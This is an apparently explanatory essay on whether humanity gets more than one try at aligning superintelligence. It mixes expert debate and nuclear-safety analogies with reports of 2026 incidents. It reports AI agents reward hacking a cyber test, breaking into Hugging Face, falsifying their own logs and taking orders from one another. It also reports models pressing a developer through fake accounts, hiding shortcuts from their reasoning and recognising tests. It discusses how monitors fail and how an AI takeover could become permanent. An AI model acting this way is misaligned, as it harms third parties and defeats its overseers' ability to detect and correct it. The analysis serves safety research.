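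Yudkowsky chose his examples because they failed, so they cannot show how often first attempts fail. Viking 1 was itself NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it succeeded. In most of his examples, another attempt was also possible. After losing Mars Observer, NASA launched a new orbiter in 1996 with copies of several of the lost instruments, and Soviet engineers modified their remaining reactors after Chernobyl.

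Another weakness of the Maginot Line comparison is that Germany also had only one chance to win quickly, and its plan succeeded. A misaligned AI system would likewise be unable to rehearse a takeover under real conditions, and people would learn from a failed attempt. Humans would still be at a disadvantage, because they could not recover from losing once, while other AI systems could try later.

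### What critics say about weaker systems

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there could be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. Christiano expects companies to keep training AI systems as the systems gradually become more capable, so nobody would have to apply a method developed for weak systems directly to a vastly stronger one. He also expects slightly weaker systems to be speeding up research, including alignment research, before any system could overpower humanity.

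The two men also disagree about deception. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable AI system might deliberately behave well to fool its developers. If deception emerges at a typical point among the problems of superintelligence, about half of them would appear later, when systems might already be hiding them. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can then study the other problems, and if they don't, they have lost anyway. His reply undermines the idea that researchers must solve each of dozens of hidden problems without being able to observe it, but it relies heavily on their solving deception and knowing that the solution works.

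Christiano is not very optimistic. People usually solve engineering problems because their products would fail otherwise, but he thinks companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He therefore believes having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, disagreed with Christiano on this point. He thought commercial pressure might force companies to solve some alignment problems, since nobody could use an AI system to run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things. He also suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers several chances to respond. Commercial pressure should help with failures that customers notice, but it would help less with a system that ran the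 grid perfectly until it had a reason to stop.

MacAskill hopes that humans can align AI systems slightly weaker than AGI, use them to help align AGI, and then use AGI to help align something stronger. He asks how anyone could be confident that all this work would be insufficient, especially if people also gained time by controlling systems they did not trust or making deals with them.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, answered with the example of a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but at some point the general becomes able to stage a coup, and his loyalty before then may not reliably predict what he will do afterwards. Bensinger argued that even if the ruler could read the general's mind and stop him thinking about a coup while he was weak, that fix would still have to work once a coup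 could succeed. Although the example shows that gradual growth does not guarantee safety, it does not show that such fixes would fail, so MacAskill's question remains open.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier argues that if AI progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance to solve the alignment problem. She thinks the book's case for certain doom requires a sharp break between present systems and superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not justify expecting one.

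Another MIRI researcher answered that work on present systems is relevant but insufficient. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid too late to send more than one spacecraft. Everything engineers have learned from previous missions will help them, but if they miss, everyone dies. A failed takeover attempt by an AI system would also teach people something, but not what it is like to deal with a system that could succeed. The comparison depends on timing, since an asteroid found ten years earlier might allow a second spacecraft.

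Collier replied that an AI could be superintelligent without being able to take over the world. She expects a wide range of AI systems that surpass human experts but could not defeat humanity on their own, partly because projects such as engineering a disease would need many slow experiments. What people do while AI is at that stage could decide the outcome. She agreed that the risk was unacceptably high but objected to the claim that every plan must fail.

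### How much would carry over

Both sides think that people can learn from weaker AI systems, and that a misaligned system able to defeat humanity would leave no chance to try again. They disagree about how much of what researchers learn from the weaker systems would still hold for one that powerful.

If a system has never had anything to gain by misbehaving, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act when it did. A reliable way of reading a system's goals from its internal workings would provide stronger evidence, because it would not depend on what the system had chosen to do. But researchers would still have to show that the method worked on more capable systems, which might represent their goals differently.

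Researchers can safely test part of this by developing a safety method on one AI model and checking whether it works on a stronger model that is still too weak to take over. If the method keeps working through several generations, that is a reason to expect it to work on the next. But researchers cannot give a system a real chance to take over the world to see what it does. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that people might not find out which side was right until it was too late.

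A failure would also have to be of a particular kind to rule out a second chance. Carlsmith points out that training may not produce power-seeking systems by default, even when people are unsure whether an AI system is secretly seeking power. A system that cheated on its tasks but did not seek power could do a lot of damage and still leave people able to replace it. The need to succeed on the first critical try therefore shows how bad a serious mistake would be, but not, by itself, that one is likely.

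### Two nuclear predictions

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Physicists had to rule this out by calculation, because if the atmosphere had ignited, the first nuclear test would have killed everyone.

Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work and never believed in the danger, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in the report LA-602. It is unclear how closely the report followed the wartime calculations.

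They compared two quantities. Hot nitrogen nuclei in the air could fuse and release energy, while hot electrons would lose energy as radiation, which would mostly escape. The fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. If G is the rate of gain and L the rate of loss at a temperature T, the safety factor is

$$s(T) = \frac{L(T)}{G(T)}$$

and a self-sustaining fire requires s to be less than 1.

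Where the physicists were uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react very readily and that all the energy from each reaction would stay nearby. Even so, the safety factor never fell below 1. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than one kilogram.

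Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report on a further safeguard. In a large enough volume of hot air, electrons would lose extra energy in collisions with light, which would cool the reaction further. The physicists still wanted more work on the problem because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Two scientists at Lawrence Livermore revisited it in 1979 and found that no explosion could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the ocean had 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite it.

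Physicists made a serious mistake about another thermonuclear reaction. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they thought would contribute little to the explosion, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

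The designers' prediction would have been wrong even with perfect arithmetic, because they had left out an important reaction. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy gain by the same factor of 2.5, its lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64. That would not have meant that the atmosphere could burn, because no bomb could heat enough air to the required temperature and the assumptions were already pessimistic. But such an error shows why the physicists needed several independent safeguards. In *The Precipice*, Ord contrasts the two predictions and argues that such calculations were not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

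The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar concern in 1946, before an underwater nuclear test. He wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in new territory. He was wrong to worry about the oceans, but the Castle Bravo test showed that experts could overlook something important even in a bomb they had designed.

### Whether AI has a comparable calculation

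Superintelligence has no equivalent of LA-602, the Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists knew which forces acted between nuclei, and they could compare the gain and loss of energy in the same units. AI researchers have no agreed way to measure how strongly a system is inclined to seek power, or how much oversight would be enough to stop it. Unlike the nitrogen in the atmosphere, the system might also recognise their safeguards and work around them.

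*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, roughly estimates how often one safety method would succeed. The method is a chain much like MacAskill's, in which trusted AI models supervise a stronger model that then helps supervise the next. The estimates are based on how models of different abilities performed against each other in four games. For a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger side would normally win about ten times out of eleven, the estimated success rates for supervision were 52 per cent in debates, 13.5 per cent in a game of hidden identities, 10 per cent at finding deliberate flaws in code and 9.4 per cent in wargames.

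These figures are far too low to be reassuring, but they are not estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. The games are simple compared with supervising a real system, and developers could use several safeguards at once or keep the gap between models smaller. The calculation also assumes performance will follow the same pattern in much stronger systems. If a new ability changed how such a system could escape supervision, the estimate could fail for the same reason as the Castle Bravo prediction.

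A developer could instead argue that its AI system is too weak to take over, whatever its goals. This may be easier to support with tests, but Carlsmith notes that relying on this claim can also be a critical try. If the developer has underestimated the system, people could discover the mistake too late.

### What could make a takeover permanent

Human regimes have not lasted forever, even when they controlled a powerful army. An AI system might be able to avoid several of the things that bring them down:

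| What ends human regimes | How an AI system might avoid it |
|---|---|
| The ruler grows old and dies | It moves to new hardware whenever the old hardware wears out |
| A successor wants something different | It hands power to exact copies of itself |
| Officials or soldiers change sides | It replaces them with copies that monitor one another |
| Citizens rebel or a foreign army invades | It controls all the weapons in every country |

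Digital storage could also protect a written goal from accidental changes. Suppose that an AI system keeps three copies of the goal, and that each has a probability p of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the system compares the copies and accepts whatever at least two of them agree on, the check can fail only if at least two are corrupted. The probability of that is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

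If p is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100 million. This assumes that errors occur independently, but a flaw in the software that compares the copies could corrupt them all.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that an institution run by AGI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set up the institution and had equipped it to defend itself. It could then spread its records and machinery widely enough to survive local disasters, and use AI systems that would keep pursuing its goals.

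Their conclusion is about what would be technically possible, and by itself gives no reason to expect that anyone would build such an institution. It also assumes that the institution could make its AI systems reliably pursue the chosen goals, which people would have failed to do if a misaligned superintelligence took over. The superintelligence might face the same problem, because to become more capable it would have to change itself or build successors, and either could end up with different goals. It could make only exact copies of itself, but even they might come into conflict if each cared mainly about its own survival.

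The effect of a preserved goal can also change as the world changes. Even if a system perfectly stored its original instruction to protect a country, it would have to decide what counted as the same country after the country's borders, people and laws had all changed.

Human extinction would be permanent even if the AI system's goals later changed. Permanent disempowerment might not require stable goals either, because one AI system could overthrow another and still leave people as powerless as the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's comparison.

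A conflict between AI systems might still give people a chance to regain control. Many colonies won independence after the Second World War had exhausted the European empires that ruled them. But the colonies' own people farmed the land, ran the railways and could take up arms, so they could govern themselves when the empires weakened. Humans who depended on AI systems for food, electricity and defence might be unable to do so, even if the systems that ruled them destroyed each other.

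## Whether weaker systems would give warning

People would have less need for a second chance if weaker AI systems exposed the danger first. A warning shot is an AI failure that does no irreversible harm but could alert people to something worse. People who expect humanity to cope with superintelligence usually expect several warning shots along the way.

There is good reason to expect weaker systems to give warning, because misbehaving is easier than getting away with it. To steal money undetected, an AI system would have to know which payments the bank checks, cover its tracks and judge when to act. If it had the inclination but lacked even one of these skills, someone would probably notice, and its developers could investigate. Companies also run so many copies of their systems that even a rare fault should show up somewhere.

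But the warning signs could fade as AI systems improve. A system that recognises tests might behave well only during them, as some drivers slow down only for speed cameras. Developers could also remove the signs by accident. If they penalise all the misbehaviour they can see, training will favour both good behaviour and misbehaviour they can't see, even if the system never planned to hide anything. Volcanoes, by contrast, give off tremors and gas whether or not geologists are measuring them.

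People will therefore get a warning if AI systems become able to do serious damage before they become able to conceal it. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided some evidence about which ability comes first.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an AI agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

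Instead, without being told to, some of the agents found one another, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company for METR, studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a piece of shared software as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, running their own code on dozens of its servers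 and copying some private data.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. Others looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. But agents sometimes got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause.

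### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

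The flags they already had would have been enough, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents searching online for solutions. On either account, the agents were reward hacking, like the system that steered its boat in circles to collect points. The published evidence contains no sign that they were trying to take over anything for its own sake or to escape from OpenAI permanently.

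Even so, the incident is relevant to the fear of a takeover. The argument that most goals give an agent reason to seek power has relied on imaginary cases, such as a theorem-proving system that seeks money. These agents had an equally narrow goal, and they collected passwords and took control of other people's computers to pursue it. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access and information that might help the group later.

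The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They showed clear interest in doing so in at least a fifth of the transcripts, and about 7 per cent contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and showed no sign of trying to deceive people. That may not last, since the same skill would work on a human reader.

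### The causes OpenAI identified

The first cause was that training had rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that such behaviour became more common as training went on.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and the flaw in some of them probably could not be exploited. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to join the message board.

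OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to improvising their own ways to message each other. Once in contact, they adopted goals from each other too easily. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

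The last cause was missing safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the products, but it also means that a model's good behaviour in one setting is limited evidence of how it will behave in another.

### A warning in plain English

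The agents left signs for weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's staff saw several of them:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to the test and the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop |
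| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared software until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand the significance of the earlier one |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it |
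| 19 July | Gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the tests |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since staff first noticed the message board.

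The agents had written down what they were doing. Current AI models usually reason in text before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought, and much of the agents' reasoning was blunt. One agent wrote that the group was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was arguably unauthorised. OpenAI had software that checks such text for misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved that version using what it knew about the incident.

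This incident is a good example for those who expect warning shots. The agents could do real damage but did not hide their reasoning from people, the harm was limited, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". But the early signs did not prevent the attack. The alert of 27 June is particularly discouraging because the staff who answered it had the facts they needed. They correctly identified the test and the message board, but did not see what this meant and let the test continue.

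A system trying to take over might also be harder to read than these agents were. They hid things from the scorer because they thought the scorer mattered to their success, but they made little effort to hide their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone was recording it. A system whose plans depended on human ignorance would have a reason to be more careful.

Incidents at other developers took even longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not discover the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then searched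 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both alignment problems in system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a new model.

### When the reasoning stops mentioning the cheating

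The Hugging Face investigation depended on readable reasoning, and developers can make this reasoning less reliable as evidence without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. The model mentioned shortcuts much less often in its reasoning but kept taking them.

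Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

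If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The experiment was small and used a model that Google did not release, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. A longer run or a heavier penalty might have reduced that share further.

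Wijk and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agents wrote so openly partly because the company tries not to train on their reasoning. It is hard to avoid this in every training run. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists a similar problem at Anthropic, where the reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, which can change how it behaves. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a fault shows up in a fraction q of the runs in which a model does not recognise a test. Suppose also that the model recognises a fraction e of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. The probability that N independent tests all miss the fault is

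$$P(\text{miss}) = \bigl(1 - q(1-e)\bigr)^N$$

If the fault shows up once in 1,000 runs and the model never recognises a test, 3,000 tests have only a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and hides the fault in those, the chance of missing it rises to 74 per cent. Developers could compensate by running ten times as many tests, but no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

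Existing models sometimes notice that they are being tested. In one automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts, according to Anthropic's system card from September 2025. The true rate of recognition may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

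Developers still list as an unsolved problem that models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models better at acting covertly, than the company believes. According to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. This result is consistent with a safe model, but also with an unsafe one that recognised the tests.

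Experts can disagree about why a model behaved as it did even when they have the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested.

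Evaluation awareness does not always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and they misbehaved because they were determined to pass it. A model that aims for a high score will therefore often reveal its misalignment in tests. The models most likely to go undetected are those that pursue a different goal and behave well so that they can achieve it later. There is no confirmed case of a released model with a plan of that kind, but there would also be none if such models were concealing their plans successfully.

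### Current judgements about loss of control

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but it noted early signs of behaviour that could lead to one. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers might miss dangerous abilities before release.

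Six months later, OpenAI said that its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". The Hugging Face attack was not a loss of control in the February report's full sense, because OpenAI could still end the tests once it understood what was happening. But the agents had worked together for days towards a goal that no person had given them, whereas in February experts had been reassured by AI systems' failures on longer tasks.

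In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its July models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

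They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so it is not conclusive. But if the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, that safety will not last as they improve. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

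### Catching misalignment without a theory of it

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they have not solved the alignment problem. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he compares his plan to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would look for misalignment with several largely independent methods, such as examining a model's internal workings, trying to provoke it into misbehaving and monitoring it after release. If they found a problem, they would return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Bowman intends the plan for early systems at about the level of human experts, not for aligning a superintelligence.

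The plan works best if the methods' mistakes are unrelated. Four methods that each miss one misaligned model in five would then all miss the same model only once in 625. But their mistakes could easily be related. A model that recognised tests, or had learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, might fool several methods at once.

Researchers at MIRI doubt that measurement is enough without a theory of how such minds work. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that finding a dangerous plan in a moderately capable AI system would not tell anyone how to build a stronger system without one. He also warned that if developers train a system until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, the training will partly improve the system's thoughts and partly produce thoughts the detector can't find. Google's accident is a small example of the second problem.

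Bowman's plan puts less pressure on the signs than Google's penalty did, because developers would restart training a few times rather than penalise the reasoning at every step. Retrying until a model passes is still a form of selection, however. Suppose that a fraction f of training attempts produce a misaligned model, that the tests miss a fraction m of those, and that every aligned model passes. The probability that the first model to pass is misaligned is

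$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)}$$

If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model and the tests miss one in five of those, developers who keep trying until a model passes will end up with a misaligned one 17 per cent of the time. If nine attempts in ten produce a misaligned model, the figure rises to 64 per cent. Bowman's four independent methods, each with the same miss rate, would reduce that 64 per cent to about 1.4 per cent.

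Both sides could accept this arithmetic. Yudkowsky expects nearly every attempt to go wrong, and he expects the tests to fail together once a system is capable enough to understand them. A theory would help with both problems by making good attempts more common and by showing whether a change had removed the fault or only its symptoms. Bowman is betting that developers can manage without such a theory for systems at roughly human level.

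For agents like those at OpenAI, his bet looks reasonable. They reasoned in plain English, researchers could measure their cheating becoming more common during training, and OpenAI could trace much of it to tasks that rewarded the wrong thing. But a misaligned system that recognised every test and kept signs of misalignment out of its reasoning would pass at the first attempt, and its developers would have no reason to try again.

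## Whether warnings lead to correction

An AI failure helps as a warning only if it occurs while people can still prevent something worse, and if people notice it, identify its cause and act on that cause. OpenAI's staff had a warning when they traced the alert of 27 June to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue.

If each of the four steps has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all four succeed is 24 per cent. With three independent opportunities of this kind, the chance that at least one led to correction would be 56 per cent. The opportunities probably would not be independent, because the same companies and governments would respond each time and might repeat their mistakes.

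### Eight criteria

Some researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI have proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would work. They fit into the four steps:

| Step | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | Likely | It could plausibly happen |
| | Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse |
| People notice it | Visceral | It makes an impression |
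| | Sudden | Its effects come close enough together to feel like a single moment |
| | Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change |
| They identify the cause | Attribution | They believe that AI caused it |
| They act | Backlash | They turn against further AI development instead of asking for more |
| | Available response | Someone has a workable policy ready and is in a position to promote it |

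An event's technical seriousness has little to do with how strongly people feel its effects. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline damaged no equipment, but it left Americans queuing for petrol. Gradual change can also make alarming events seem ordinary. Armies have introduced armed robots one step at a time, so when Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian machines, mainly people who follow the defence industry took notice.

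The criteria treat backlash as success, which assumes that restraining AI development is the right correction. Someone who thinks better monitoring would be enough could consider a warning shot successful even if it caused no backlash. The attribution criterion also depends on what people believe, so an event could meet it even if AI was not responsible. The criteria are therefore better at predicting whether an event will lead to restrictions than whether people will learn the right lesson from it.

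### An AI-assisted pandemic

A terrorist could plausibly use an AI system to design a disease that kills millions of people, because AI systems can already help more people do dangerous work on pathogens. Companies try to block requests for such help but do not always succeed, and they cannot enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download. It is less certain that governments would respond in time, because a severe pandemic could keep them busy for years while AI development continued at nearly its usual pace.

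Such a pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but much harder to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. After finding the source of the new disease, investigators would also have to show that AI had made a difference, and the pathogen might carry no sign of AI's involvement. The AI company's records might help, but the company could have deleted them or might prefer not to disclose them. A careful attacker would also divide the work among several accounts or avoid monitored systems.

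Even if investigators proved that AI was involved in a disease outbreak, people might not turn against AI, because researchers would be using it to fight the disease. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a scenario in which companies argue that AI fell into the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build a better one for defence.

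The companies would be partly right, since a pandemic of this kind would be a case of misuse. Governments could respond sensibly by controlling access to AI and laboratories, and still do nothing about misalignment.

### How the Hugging Face incident compares

The attack on Hugging Face in July was much easier to attribute. OpenAI publicly named its own agents as the attackers, and the agents had left a written record of what they did. The warning also came in time, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI agent system designing and carrying out such an attack, so it surprised most people, though not researchers who had been predicting something similar.

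The incident OpenAI disclosed was not very visceral, because nobody was hurt and no service that the public depends on stopped working. People also disagreed about what it meant. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* His suspicion was hard to refute at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, and the company did not publish its technical report until five weeks after the disclosure.

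The victim, Hugging Face, showed little sign of backlash. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. Both requests were reasonable, but neither would restrain AI development.

### What OpenAI changed

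OpenAI's own response went further. In its August report, OpenAI described changes that address most of the causes it had found:

| What went wrong | What OpenAI says it is doing |
|---|---|
| Nobody had switched on the software that checks agents' reasoning | Requiring it for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Staff investigated an alert but let the test continue | Expecting staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
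| Agents reached the internet through shared software | Isolating risky work from the internet and from other internal systems |
| Agents kept trying to complete impossible tasks | Rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely |
| Agents took orders from one another | Training models to distrust unauthorised instructions |

The 30-minute rule might have stopped the tests in June, but only if someone had classed the alert as severe, and the staff misjudged its severity.

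OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules. These measures delayed valuable research, so they were more than publicity.

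Earlier warnings did not prevent similar behaviour in a new model. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. This time OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it.

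Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did not hold up OpenAI's other releases for long. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The cancellation was a successful correction if OpenAI had removed the tendency to deceive from GPT-6.2, but not if the new model had only become better at passing the tests. A short delay is compatible with either explanation.

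### The bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to restrict a system or shut it down. A company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

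The bill may not cover the incident that helped to publicise it. It applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test. Most of the attacking agents also ran on a model that OpenAI did not sell. The department could update the bill's definitions of the companies and systems it covers, but not its definition of an incident. A lawyer might argue that the agents were no longer in a structured test once they were on another company's servers, but changing the wording would be simpler.

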